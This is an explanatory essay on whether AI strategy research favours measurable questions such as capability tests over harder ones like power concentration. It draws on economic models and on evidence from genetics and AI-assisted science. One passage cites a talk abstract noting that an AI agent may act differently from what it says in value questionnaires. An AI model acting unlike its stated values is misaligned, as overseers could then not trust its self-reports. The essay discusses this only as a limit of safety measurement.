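# Streetlight Bias in AI Strategy Research: Are Measurable Questions Crowding Out Harder Ones?

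## What is the worry about measurable questions in AI strategy research?

Streetlight bias means searching where it is easiest to look more than the chance of finding something useful there justifies. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a street lamp because that is where the light is. Some people who study how humanity should handle very capable AI now worry that their own field has this bias. Researchers may be spending too much time on questions for which they have good data, and too little on harder and more important ones.

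The joke has been in print for about a century. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced it to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924, where a man searches Copley Square for a two-dollar bill he lost on Atlantic Avenue. O'Toole also found a version in a 1945 joke dictionary that has the drunk, the policeman and the lamppost. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the story into scholarship in 1964 with *The Conduct of Inquiry*, a book on method in the behavioural sciences. He called the habit of searching where the light is best "the principle of the drunkard's search" and complained that it spoiled much of the work in those sciences. The linguist Noam Chomsky told the same joke more forgivingly, saying that science is a bit like the drunk and that "it has no other choice". Both attitudes appear in the argument about AI.

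### The field and its data

AI strategy research covers what governments, companies and others should do about advanced AI, as distinct from how to build it or make it safe. Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early definition in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). Flynn called it the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI, including the political, economic, military and ethical sides. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, defined it more practically as research that informs interventions to make AI go better. The field overlaps heavily with the study of AI governance. Maas (2023), in the literature review *Advanced AI governance*, divided that work into clarifying the problem, identifying what each actor could do about it, and recommending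 policies. Maas found that most of the research on concrete questions went into reducing uncertainty about the problem.

Macrostrategy is the part of strategy research that deals with the largest and longest-run questions about humanity's future. In *Macrostrategy research*, an April 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi estimates that probably only dozens of people are dedicated to AI macrostrategy. Her clearest example of an organisation doing this work is Forethought, a small research group that started in mid-2024. She also lists the Center on Long-Term Risk, teams at several grantmakers, and the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how AI development could go.

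In the 2010s, strategy researchers had little to work with except argument. Flynn described the field as stuck on "entangled and under-defined" questions, such as whether one AI power or several would emerge and how to calm an arms race. He thought progress depended on disentanglement research, which turns a confused question into parts that other people can study, and that the talent for it was rare. He advised holding back on most concrete policy until someone had done that work. (His post now carries a note that he no longer endorses it.) In 2023, Stein-Perlman's ten ways of framing AI strategy were still mostly conceptual. They included lists of actions open to states and AI companies, rules for weighing possible futures, and theories of how events might turn out well.

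Researchers now have far more data, most prominently from capability tests. The best known of these tests is the "time horizon" of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, gives the same tasks to an AI, and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI has a predicted 50% chance of success. METR regarded any estimate above 16 hours on its earlier set of tasks as unreliable. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, according to Newsroom America's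 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Usage data comes from the companies that run the models. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index based on samples of conversations with its Claude models. In January Anthropic (2026) counted over 3,000 different work tasks and found that the ten most common made up 24% of the sampled conversations. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) breaks usage down by hour and adds the first results from a survey of how people think AI is changing their work.

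Incident records collect cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database, open to the public since 2020, groups press reports and submissions under numbered incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that identifies incidents in news from around the world. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities.

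The Act is an example of the fourth kind of material, law. *AI governance and strategy*, Barnard and Robertson's list of possible research projects, also points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in 2025, and to American controls on exporting advanced chips to China. Researchers can compare the fixed wording of such texts and look for their effects.

Barnard and Robertson wanted more empirical work, which is the opposite of the complaint in the streetlight joke. They knew of many case studies of individual regulators, but of no statistical estimate of how much a new regulatory agency reduces accidents. Their complaint is a fair reminder of why people welcomed the data. Strategy depends on how ministries and companies behave, and someone who has worked in one for years can often refute in minutes what clever outsiders have deduced about it.

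### The harder questions

Three questions come up again and again as the ones that lose out.

Power concentration here means a small group using AI to gain great and unchecked power over everyone else. When Forethought launched publicly in 2025, its agenda included how to govern an automated military. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, and it is not obvious what would provide that check in an army of machines.

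Value choice is the question of which values AI systems and the institutions that use them should serve. An example from the same agenda is what rights to give digital beings, if any ever exist.

A long-run trajectory is the path civilisation takes over centuries or longer, including outcomes that become hard to reverse. For example, Forethought asks how humanity should allocate the resources of space, where the first arrangement could last a very long time.

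People do work on all of these questions. MATS, a research training programme, offers Forethought placements with mentoring on power concentration and space governance, according to its page *Forethought*. Forethought has also published pieces such as "What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?" The complaint is about how much effort these questions get compared with the ones that have data.

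A measurable question, by contrast, is one on which researchers can gather data now and soon find out if they were wrong. Other people can also check the result without having to trust them. The wait can be as short as a few weeks. In March, Anthropic (2026) published an analysis of conversations from 5 to 12 February, less than six weeks after the last of them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, independently checked the time horizon by recomputing the figures for 26 AIs on 228 tasks with more flexible statistics. He found that a rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This is a specific reason to be careful about reading the chart as a steady climb.

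Macrostrategy researchers rarely get corrections like that. 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that they often won't be able to check their conclusions against reality, partly because the AI systems and political dynamics they theorise about do not exist yet.

The boundary is not sharp, though, and it does not follow the divisions between topics. METR could measure skill at judging philosophical arguments, but only by comparison with human judges, while a computer can mark many coding tasks by itself. A measurable topic can also be measured badly. *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, a talk abstract, applies the phrase to questionnaires that ask a language model to describe its values or say what it would do in an imagined situation. It objects that an AI agent, which can actually carry out actions, may respond to the same situation very differently. The agent's behavior can be measured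 too, but doing so takes more work.

### Tractable work and gamed measures

Tractability, meaning how much progress a given amount of extra effort produces on a question, is a good reason to choose one question over another. But a sound choice of tractable work can look identical to streetlight bias from the outside.

John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), opens *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with the story of the drunk and the policeman, and argues that most people in AI safety are searching under the lamp. His main explanation is selection. Alice, a newcomer, takes on a hard problem, correctly sees after a few months that she has made no headway, and moves to something else. Bob takes on an easier problem and gets results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. His results are easy to see, even though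 it is hard to measure whether they improve humanity's chances of survival. As this repeats across a field, most of the people left in it are Bobs. Wentworth's second, more psychological explanation is that people glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to approach it, and turn to something easier before they have properly thought about it.

Wentworth admits that, on the selection story, the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on. He also assumes that the field is searching in the wrong place and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. One reviewer of the post replied that much of what he calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, and that he got some checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of trainees in the field. Another reviewer found the description of streetlighting insightful. The post is about technical safety research,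 so it is more useful for suggesting a mechanism to look for in strategy research than as evidence that the mechanism operates there. Whether a lean toward measurable questions is a mistake depends on marginal return, the value of adding one more researcher or dollar to a question given the resources it already has.

Streetlight bias is also easy to confuse with the damage people do when they turn a measure into a target. Volkswagen built diesel cars that could detect an emissions test and run cleaner during it, and Barnard and Robertson suggest this as a case study for anyone who designs AI tests. It isn't an example of streetlight bias, because the regulators were right to measure exhaust fumes and the company cheated.

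*Measuring is not enough anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who built capability tests, including one of METR's tasks, raises the related worry that the time-horizon chart may speed up the progress it records, much as Moore's law became a timetable for chipmakers. The essay gives the example of the venture capital firm Sequoia, which treats the chart as the exponential curve to bet on. The essayist suspects that AI companies also aim for higher results on it, and if so, the chart could have this effect. A commenter replied that AI capabilities depend on computing power and discoveries, not on what people hope to see on a chart, and that several of the models on it came out before METR published it in March 2025. The essay's evidence is mostly a handful of prominent articles, as its writer more or less concedes, so the charge remains a plausible suspicion. Even if it is correct, it concerns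 how investors and companies use a measurement, while streetlight bias concerns how researchers divide their effort, which they could do badly even if nobody outside the field ever saw the chart. The essay addresses researchers' effort at the end, where it urges evaluators to spend less time measuring general capabilities and more on work that pushes AI development in a better direction.

### What would have to be true

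The worry combines three claims: that AI strategy researchers favor measurable questions, that they do so because those questions are measurable, and that this does more harm than good. People tend to assert these claims together, but each needs its own kind of evidence.

Researchers can check whether attention favors measurable questions by counting the work on each topic. Strauss (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, sorted AI safety papers by topic, and researchers could do the same with jobs, grants or conference talks. It is harder to decide which questions count as measurable and how much attention they should get, since not all questions deserve equal attention.

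Counting papers cannot establish why some questions get more attention than others. Companies may pay for capability tests because regulators and customers want them. Researchers may avoid the subject of power because it is politically awkward, or because they trained in computer science rather than history. To separate the effect of measurability from these other explanations, researchers could compare questions that are equally important but not equally measurable, or check whether attention shifts when new data appears. Some informal testimony suggests that ease matters. In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, Ngo (2024) is concerned because evaluations are an unusually easy type of research to start. Ngo tells people who cannot say what action their evaluation should lead to that working this out is often more valuable than running the evaluation, and that often nobody else will do it.

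Whether favouring measurable questions does more harm than good is a separate question. Researchers might favour them purely because they are measurable and still be right to, if capability data eventually makes the harder questions answerable. Flynn hoped for nearly the reverse, that conceptual work would come first and open up tractable questions for everyone else. Deciding between these views requires estimating what an extra researcher would achieve on each kind of question, and that estimate is very hard to check for the questions that lack data.

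## When is it a mistake to study what is easiest to study?

Studying the easiest question first is often sensible. In a talk on how to choose good causes, Cotton-Barratt (2016) compared the choice to sending people to dig for gold in two places. One has a little gold that is very easy to get out, and the other has much more gold that takes more work to extract. The first person should go to the easy place but will take most of what is there, so the next ten should go to the large deposit. Similarly, whether a researcher should take up an easy question depends on how many others already work on it.

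### The best split

The essay *Concave and convex altruism* puts this idea into a formula. It multiplies the importance of a problem by its tractability and by the natural logarithm of the effort people put into it. If *a* stands for importance times tractability, and *x* for the number of researchers, then:

value of the work = *a* × ln(*x*)

Because value grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, every doubling adds the same amount. Going from 5 people to 10 helps as much as going from 50 to 100.

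The essay warns that the logarithm is a fairly critical assumption. Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect logarithmic returns in research. Suppose a field has many separate problems, and about as many take one to ten weeks as take ten to a hundred. If researchers solve the quick ones first, the second batch takes about ten times as much work. It brings about the same benefit if slow problems are no more valuable on average than quick ones. In a companion essay, *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), he reports that data on drug approvals and on past research progress support the prediction. But he also says the approximation can fail near the beginning of a field, which is where most macrostrategy questions are.

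One more researcher on a question adds about *a*/*x*, the slope of the formula. If *a*/*x* is higher on one question than on another, moving a researcher from the second to the first raises the total. The best split therefore makes *a*/*x* equal across all questions, so each question should have researchers in proportion to its *a*.

An invented field has 110 researchers and two questions. The measurable question has importance 2 and tractability 3, so its *a* is 6. The hard question has importance 10 and tractability 0.5, so its *a* is 5. The best split is 60 people on the measurable question and 50 on the hard one. If the actual split is 105 and 5, one more person adds 6/105, or about 0.057, on the measurable question and 5/5, or 1, on the hard one, which is 17.5 times as much. The field achieves only what 52 researchers could with the best split, so it wastes the equivalent of 58 people.

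Now suppose the hard question's tractability is really 0.05. Its *a* drops to 0.5, and the best split becomes about 101.5 and 8.5. The same split of 105 and 5 is nearly right, and it wastes the equivalent of one researcher. At a tractability of 0.005, even five people on the hard question are too many.

| Tractability of the hard question | Best split of 110 researchers | Value of one more person on the hard question at 105 and 5, relative to the measurable one | Researchers wasted at 105 and 5 |
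|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 and 50 | 17.5 times | about 58 |
| 0.05 | 101.5 and 8.5 | 1.75 times | about 1 |
| 0.005 | 109 and 1 | 0.175 times | about 3 |

So a head count alone can't show whether a field has streetlight bias. That also depends on tractability, which nobody has measured for questions such as value choice. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls tractability "solvability" and defines it as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. Its scoring table has five rows, from 0.01% to 100%, with a tenfold difference between neighbouring rows. In the example, a difference of one row separates a serious bias from a nearly sound allocation. 80,000 Hours also says that solvability is typically the hardest factor to score, because it requires anticipating the future, and that the scores usually come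 from judgement calls where progress needs new techniques.

Under this formula, though, people who defend a lopsided split have to show more than that the hard question is hard. In the first version of the example, the measurable question is already six times as tractable, and the hard one still deserves nearly half the researchers because it is five times as important. For a split of 105 and 5 to be exactly right, the measurable question would have to be 105 times as tractable. If doubling the effort on the measurable question would solve a tenth of what remains, doubling the effort on the hard one would have to solve less than a thousandth. Some questions may be that intractable, and some people doubt that the hard ones can be answered reliably at all, but that is a strong claim to make about a question only five people have worked on.

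### What researchers get rewarded for

In a real field, researchers choose their own questions instead of having a formula assign them, and they choose partly by what brings them jobs, grants and publications. Economists have a standard model of what happens when only some kinds of work bring rewards.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. It starts from a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to drill basic skills and stop encouraging things the tests don't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

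In the model, the worker earns a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with measured performance. The worker also enjoys working up to a point, so even without a bonus they will put in some hours and are willing to divide them between the tasks however the employer asks. Once there is a bonus, only time spent on the measured task raises the worker's pay, so all of their attention goes to that task. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer ends up with nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this case is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the measured task is valuable and the measure is accurate.

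Suppose an AI strategy researcher on a two-year contract can either test how well AI models write code or study what would stop an automated army from carrying out a coup. The tests will produce a paper within months, with figures that a reviewer can check and a hiring committee can understand. The coup study may produce nothing that outsiders can judge. Even if the researcher, the funder and the reviewers all think the coup question matters more, the researcher has more to gain from running the tests. The political scientist Allan Dafoe describes incentives of this kind in the field in *AI Governance* (2020). Grant applicants do better with a compelling and concrete story about what their research will deliver, and careers depend heavily on written output.

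This differs from Wentworth's account, in which the people who choose hard problems get discouraged and leave them. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the same person stays and does different work. (Hoelzemann and colleagues have modelled yet another route, in which data about one option discourages people from exploring others.)

Rewards for measurable work can, however, help the harder work too if doing one makes the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that rewarding teachers for basic skills becomes more attractive if teaching those skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking. Someone who spends a year testing AI agents might likewise become better at thinking about what a small group could do with them. The rewards do the most damage when the two kinds of work require different skills and compete for the same hours, which seems more likely for a question like the rights of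 digital beings.

The model also assumes a single employer who knows what the job is for, whereas a researcher answers to several funders, journals and employers who may disagree about what the research is for. There is some evidence from biology that funding terms change what scientists do. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which had short review cycles and deliverables set in advance. Azoulay and colleagues found that the Howard Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into newer lines of research. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH* suggests that the effect is too large to be true and points out that Howard Hughes funds a narrow elite. Even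 if the result is right, it concerns tolerance for failure and deadlines. Both groups worked in life science, where data is plentiful, so the study supports the general idea that incentives steer research but provides little evidence about whether they steer it away from questions that have no data.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the tasks hardest to monitor into one job and the easiest into another. The employer can then offer strong rewards for the easily monitored tasks without drawing effort away from the others. For AI strategy, this would mean hiring some people only for the hard questions and not judging them by how many papers they publish.

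### Value beyond the answers

So far the calculation has treated research as a way of getting answers. Dafoe calls this the product model and says it suits work with a well-defined goal, such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine. For AI governance research, he estimates that perhaps 80% of the value comes from its other effects. Research makes people more competent, gives thoughtful people authority, connects them to one another and to decision-makers, trains newcomers, and spreads a shared understanding of the risks.

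Dafoe's example is international control of AI, where he predicts that any plan written many years in advance is almost guaranteed to fail because too much depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others see the danger of an arms race. But the attempt to control them in 1945 and 1946 depended on Soviet and American bargaining, technical details and the personalities of a few officials. It helped then to have experts available who could adapt what they knew and whom the people in power trusted. Trying to write a plan can produce such experts even if the plan is useless.

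Counting these other benefits need not change the best split. If they make all research five times as valuable, every *a* rises fivefold and the best split stays the same. It also stays the same if each researcher produces the same amount of expertise and connections on any question, but a bad split then matters less. If we take the formula's totals literally and these benefits make up 80% of the value, one more person on the hard question in the first example would be worth about 1.7 times as much as one more on the measurable question, down from 17.5.

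These benefits change the best split only if some questions produce more of them than others. Dafoe's example suggests that hard questions might. If five years of work on a question yielded no answer, the question would score close to zero for tractability, but the work could still produce the only people ready to advise a government in a crisis. Judging tractability by answers alone would then understate the case for hard questions. But measurable work also builds expertise, and it may build credibility better because outsiders can check it. Good newcomers are also easier to identify when their results can be right or wrong. Dafoe doesn't compare the two kinds of question, and he adds that it may still be best to concentrate on producing good research.

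The 80% is also a personal estimate from 2020, when the field was small. Dafoe expected the answers themselves to become more valuable as particular problems grew urgent and needed a written solution. Legislators are now drafting and passing laws on advanced AI, so the figure is probably lower today, at least for the questions those laws address.

### Where the formula can mislead

People disagree about importance as well as tractability. 80,000 Hours says that its comparisons of scale are very sensitive to worldview and values, including how much weight to give to future people and non-humans. Someone who thinks the hard question in the first example has importance 2 instead of 10 should want about 16 people on it, not 50. The choice of categories can also bias the formula's results. 80,000 Hours notes that a narrow, carefully chosen problem tends to look better than a broad one. Comparing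 "time horizons on coding tasks" with "the long-run future" therefore favors the first even before anyone assigns scores.

The formula adds up the value of each question separately, although work on one can affect another. Dafoe points out that technical and political work can support each other, since better ways to verify what an AI developer is doing could make international agreements easier. In another of his examples, progress on managing competition between AI developers could reduce the need for progress on safety. If capability tests make questions about power more tractable, the testers deserve some of the credit for later progress on them, and a split of researchers that favors testing is easier to justify. But this benefit depends on having enough people working on power to use the results.

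A harder problem can also deserve more people in total, which the formula rules out when importance stays the same. *In some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest* describes two people who disagree about a grave risk. One thinks that about a hundred people could eliminate it. The other thinks that each additional person achieves a tenth as much, but that humanity should keep adding people even if it takes a million. The pessimist wants a far larger total effort, but this view still gives a single researcher choosing a question today a reason to work on something else, as long as other people's choices don't change.

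The most important limit for a tiny field is that a hard question may need a minimum number of researchers before anyone makes progress. In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) looked for such a minimum in the official 2008 assessment of British university research. In most subjects, quality per researcher rose with group size up to a certain point, then rose more slowly or levelled off. They put the critical mass at half that size, because a new recruit would do more for the subject by joining a large group than by joining one below the critical mass. They estimated the critical mass at 12.5 people for politics and international studies, 9.5 for philosophy and theology, 5.3 for economics and at most 2 for pure mathematics.

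These figures are only loosely relevant to the number of people a question needs, since people working on the same question may be in different places. The idea of a critical mass is also contested. A follow-up paper, *Academic research groups* (2015), acknowledges that several analyses of citation counts found no evidence for one. 80,000 Hours argues in *Stop assuming 'declining returns' in small charities* that small organisations get more from each unit of input as they grow, partly because they can spread fixed costs. But it says in its framework that this is more likely within organisations than across whole problem areas.

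If a minimum does exist, comparing the value of one more person on each question can give the wrong answer. Suppose that nobody makes progress on the hard question in the first example until ten people are working on it, and that the formula applies from that point. With five people on it, a sixth would achieve nothing. *Concave and convex altruism* calls this a "valley of zero marginal impact". Every researcher on the measurable question would be right to stay there, given what the others are doing, but the field would be far better off if 45 of them moved together. A funder who paid for one extra post at a time would never find that out.

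## Has available data narrowed research in other fields?

The most detailed evidence comes from human genetics. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link between a gene called APOA1 and Tangier disease, a rare condition in which people have extremely little HDL cholesterol in their blood. Later studies concentrated on that gene, and researchers did not discover until 1999 that mutations in a different gene, ABCA1, cause the disease. Researchers studying Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, had only weak leads at first, so they searched more widely. They found the gene responsible in 1991, eight years before the cause of Tangier disease was known, although scientists had published about the same number of papers on each disease.

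In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024), Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues use this pair of cases to suggest that a fairly good early result can hold a field back more than a bad one. They support the idea with a mathematical model, a laboratory experiment and a study of thousands of diseases.

### Why everyone picks the known project

In the model, several people choose among projects of low, medium or high value. Everyone knows how common each value is, but not which projects have it. In each of two periods, people take turns choosing a project, and they can see what the others chose but not what it was worth. After the first period, everyone learns the value of every project that anyone tried. In the second period, people can pick the best of these or try something new. Each person receives the full value of the project they choose, however many others choose it too.

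Suppose five people choose among five projects over two periods. Each project has a 60% chance of being worth 0, a 30% chance of being worth 3, and a 10% chance of being worth 10. Without any data, all the projects look alike, so people spread out to learn as much as possible. Each expects 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 in the first period. In the second, they all switch to the best project that anyone found. There is a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, chance that at least one of the five is worth 10, and a 0.6⁵, or 8%, chance that all five are worthless. That leaves a 51% chance that the best project is worth 3. Each person therefore expects 0.41 × 10 + 0.51 × 3, or about 5.6, in the second period, and about 7.5 in total.

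Now suppose everyone knows from the start that a particular project is worth 3. Anyone who chooses it twice gets 6. Someone who tries an unknown project first expects only 1.9 in the first period, a loss of 1.1. In return, they have a 10% chance of finding a project worth 7 more than the known one, which adds 0.7 to what they expect in the second period. That doesn't make up for the loss, so all five people choose the known project both times. Each gets 6 instead of 7.5, and the chance of finding a high-value project falls from 41% to zero.

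Each person ignores how their search could help the others. If one of them found a better project, all five could use it, so the expected gain to the group is 3.5, while the cost is still 1.1. If four people tried the unknown projects and the fifth took the known one, they would average about 7.5 each, as much as with no data. In this example, the group loses because everyone waits for someone else to explore, not because the data itself is harmful.

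With the same numbers, data on a failure is much less harmful than data on a moderate success:

| Value of the project revealed at the start | Expected total per person | Chance that the group finds a high-value project |
|---|---|---|
| None revealed | 7.5 | 41% |
| Low | 6.9 | 34% |
| Medium | 6 | 0% |
| High | 20 | 100% |

People who know that one project is worthless still search the other four. They do slightly worse than people with no data only because they have one fewer project that could turn out well.

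The result requires high-value projects to be rare, but not too rare. If the chance of a medium project stays at 30%, people in this example will explore on their own once the chance of a high-value one exceeds about 12%. Below about 6%, the group does at least as well with the data as without it. This range is narrow, though its lower limit falls with more projects and more people to try them.

Competition also weakens the effect. Suppose only the first three people to join a project can profit from it. Two people then have to look elsewhere, and the group has a 19% chance of finding a high-value project. If only the first person can profit from each project, four people explore and the chance rises to 34%.

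### Searching for gems

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment in December 2024 with 180 participants, recruited mainly from students in Vienna. In the main version, which 120 of them played, groups of five searched five mountains for gems over two periods. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, 20% a ruby and 20% a diamond. In one set of rounds, these were worth 1, 6 and 11. Everyone played 20 rounds. In some rounds players started with no data, and in others they started out knowing what one mountain contained.

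Groups that saw a ruby at the start earned about 5% less than groups with no data, and the share of unknown mountains they explored was 39 percentage points lower. In rounds with at least one diamond, groups with no data always found one, while groups that saw a ruby were 56% less likely to do so. Seeing a topaz had no significant effect on earnings, exploration or the chance of finding a diamond.

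The ruby raised a group's earnings in the first period but lowered them by more in the second, so the early results alone would have made the data look helpful.

The model predicts that nobody who has seen a ruby will look any further, but these groups still found a diamond in 46% of the rounds that had one. Players who were more risk-averse were more likely to start with the ruby. The researchers also set the gems' values so that the model would predict a harmful effect. The experiment is good evidence that people can fall into this trap, but it doesn't show how often real research has the same structure.

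The other 60 participants played versions with competition. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, seeing a ruby reduced exploration by 20 percentage points instead of 39, and no longer reduced earnings significantly. The chance of finding a diamond fell by about 24 points, but this result was only weakly significant. When only one player could profit from a mountain, seeing a ruby made no difference to exploration or to finding diamonds.

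### Four decades of gene research

Scientists looking for the genetic causes of a disease have more than 19,000 genes to choose from. Hoelzemann and colleagues used a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease, and counted the top 10% of links as high value, the next 30% as medium and the rest as low. For each disease, they took the best gene found before 2000 and looked at what happened up to 2019.

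The paper's headline result covers 3,864 diseases between 1980 and 2019. Diseases with a medium-value gene by 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to see a breakthrough than diseases with only low-value genes, and the breakthrough came 2.8 years later on average. The paper's main table, which covers 5,519 diseases, gives smaller effects of 10.5 points and 1.7 years. The headline figures match a separate check limited to diseases with more than 25 publications.

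The effect on breakthroughs also depends on the researchers' cutoffs. It is small and not statistically significant if they include diseases with as few as six publications, count only the top 5% of links as breakthroughs, or end the early period in 1995. The effect on exploration remains clear in all of these variations. After a medium-value discovery, scientists examined about 20% fewer new genes per paper. Within a single disease, the yearly number of new genes per paper fell by 24% after the first such discovery, and it had not been falling beforehand.

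But perhaps the diseases with medium-value genes simply had no better gene to find. To isolate the effect of the data, Hoelzemann and colleagues used human genes that have a counterpart in laboratory mice. These genes are cheaper to study, so scientists tend to study them first, whether or not they matter for a given disease. The share of these genes that are of medium value happens to vary between diseases. It is 7 of 27 candidate genes for Tangier disease, but only 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome. The researchers used this share to predict which diseases would have a medium-value find early on, and then compared outcomes.

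The mouse method produces very large estimates, a 60-point drop in the chance of a breakthrough and a 16-year delay. But its comparison group includes diseases for which scientists had found a high-value gene before 2000, and these make up more than half of the sample. Diseases with a medium-value find would look worse than these even if early data had no effect on anyone's choices. The method therefore provides little evidence on the main question, whether a medium-value find is worse than a low-value one.

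Another check looks only at diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, where there was definitely something to find. Among these, the estimated delay shrinks to about nine months and is not statistically significant. The study is fairly strong evidence that a promising result narrows the search that follows, and weaker evidence that this narrowing holds back breakthroughs.

The evidence on competition is also mixed. A medium-value find made a breakthrough about 17 percentage points less likely among the quarter of diseases with the fewest lead scientists, but had no significant effect among the quarter with the most. That fits the model, but the estimates for the diseases with the most lead scientists are very imprecise. The estimated delays are also almost the same, at 2.5 years for the quarter with the fewest and 2.3 years for the quarter with the most.

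### Ease and importance

A field can also concentrate on convenient subjects without having had early success with them. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that the 16% of human genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. The most studied genes received 13 times as much attention as the least studied, but were only three to five times as likely to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait.

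Stoeger and colleagues could largely predict how much scientists had written about a gene from its physical and biological properties, many of which affect how easy the gene is to study with traditional methods. The rank correlation between predicted and actual publications was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. It rose to 0.87 when they added the number of publications on matching genes in other organisms. Properties of this kind, together with how early scientists had reported on the matching genes, predicted funding from the US National Institutes of Health with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.43 for known links between genes and diseases. Funding therefore seems to have depended more on how easy genes were to study than on their known medical relevance. Geneticists can make this comparison because they have measures of a gene's importance that don't depend on its popularity,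 but AI strategy researchers have no equivalent measures for their questions.

More data doesn't automatically correct the imbalance. Some experiments now test thousands of genes at once. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, little-studied genes often turn up as hits in these experiments, but researchers drop them when they summarise and write up the results. Grants don't necessarily help either. Stoeger and colleagues found that the National Institutes of Health's programmes for exploratory and innovative research reproduced the same imbalance, with 5% of genes accounting for half of the publications. They estimated that, at the current pace, scientists would need at least five decades to study every gene sufficiently.

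In economics, a preference for certain methods may narrow research. Akerlof (2020), in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, argues that the discipline rewards "hard" work (precise models and statistics) and so ignores important problems that people can only approach in a "soft" way. In the slides for an earlier talk, *Sins of Omission* (2017), he calls this a "multi-tasking problem", the same problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled with teachers and test scores. Akerlof, a Nobel laureate in economics, knows the profession well, but his argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how much economists leave out.

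A bias in what researchers study doesn't necessarily make their answers wrong. Research on whether climate change causes violent conflict has concentrated heavily on Africa and on places that already have wars, and some critics concluded that the literature exaggerates the link. Levy (2018), in *Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate-conflict claims*, agrees that the choice of cases is uneven but argues that a more representative set could just as well reveal a stronger link. He adds that correcting this kind of bias generally increases estimates. One of the criticised studies examined land disputes in Mali because a link was especially likely to appear there, which makes its failure to find evidence of one informative.

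### AI tools in science

Several recent studies ask whether scientists who use AI crowd into topics with plenty of data. The largest study of this question in the natural sciences is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024). They analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI, mostly older kinds of machine learning. They used a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects are close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

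Individual scientists still have good reason to use AI, since those who did published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. The main reason Hao and colleagues found for AI use being concentrated in certain topics was the availability of data. A topic's original impact and its priority among funders made almost no difference. They warn of research piling up "under the lamp post" and leaving behind questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data is scarce. They also say they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and a contraction of less than 5% is modest.

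Other studies also link AI use to narrower research. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) analysed 227 million works from all areas of scholarship and found that research using AI was more concentrated in a few topics than other research. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026), AI agents generated 219,655 research ideas. These ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas, and they stayed much closer to the agents' starting literature than later human work did.

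By contrast, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI score higher on two measures of novelty, including one for combining existing knowledge in new ways. Both findings could be true, because each paper might combine knowledge in an unusual way while the papers as a group cover fewer subjects.

A more direct challenge comes from AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hill and Stein, which found that after AlphaFold2 was introduced, basic research increased on proteins that previously had no structural data, compared with proteins that did. This is good evidence that researchers follow data, but here they followed it to neglected subjects. Whether new data narrows a field seems to depend on which subjects it covers, and the database of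 AlphaFold2's predictions covers nearly every protein.

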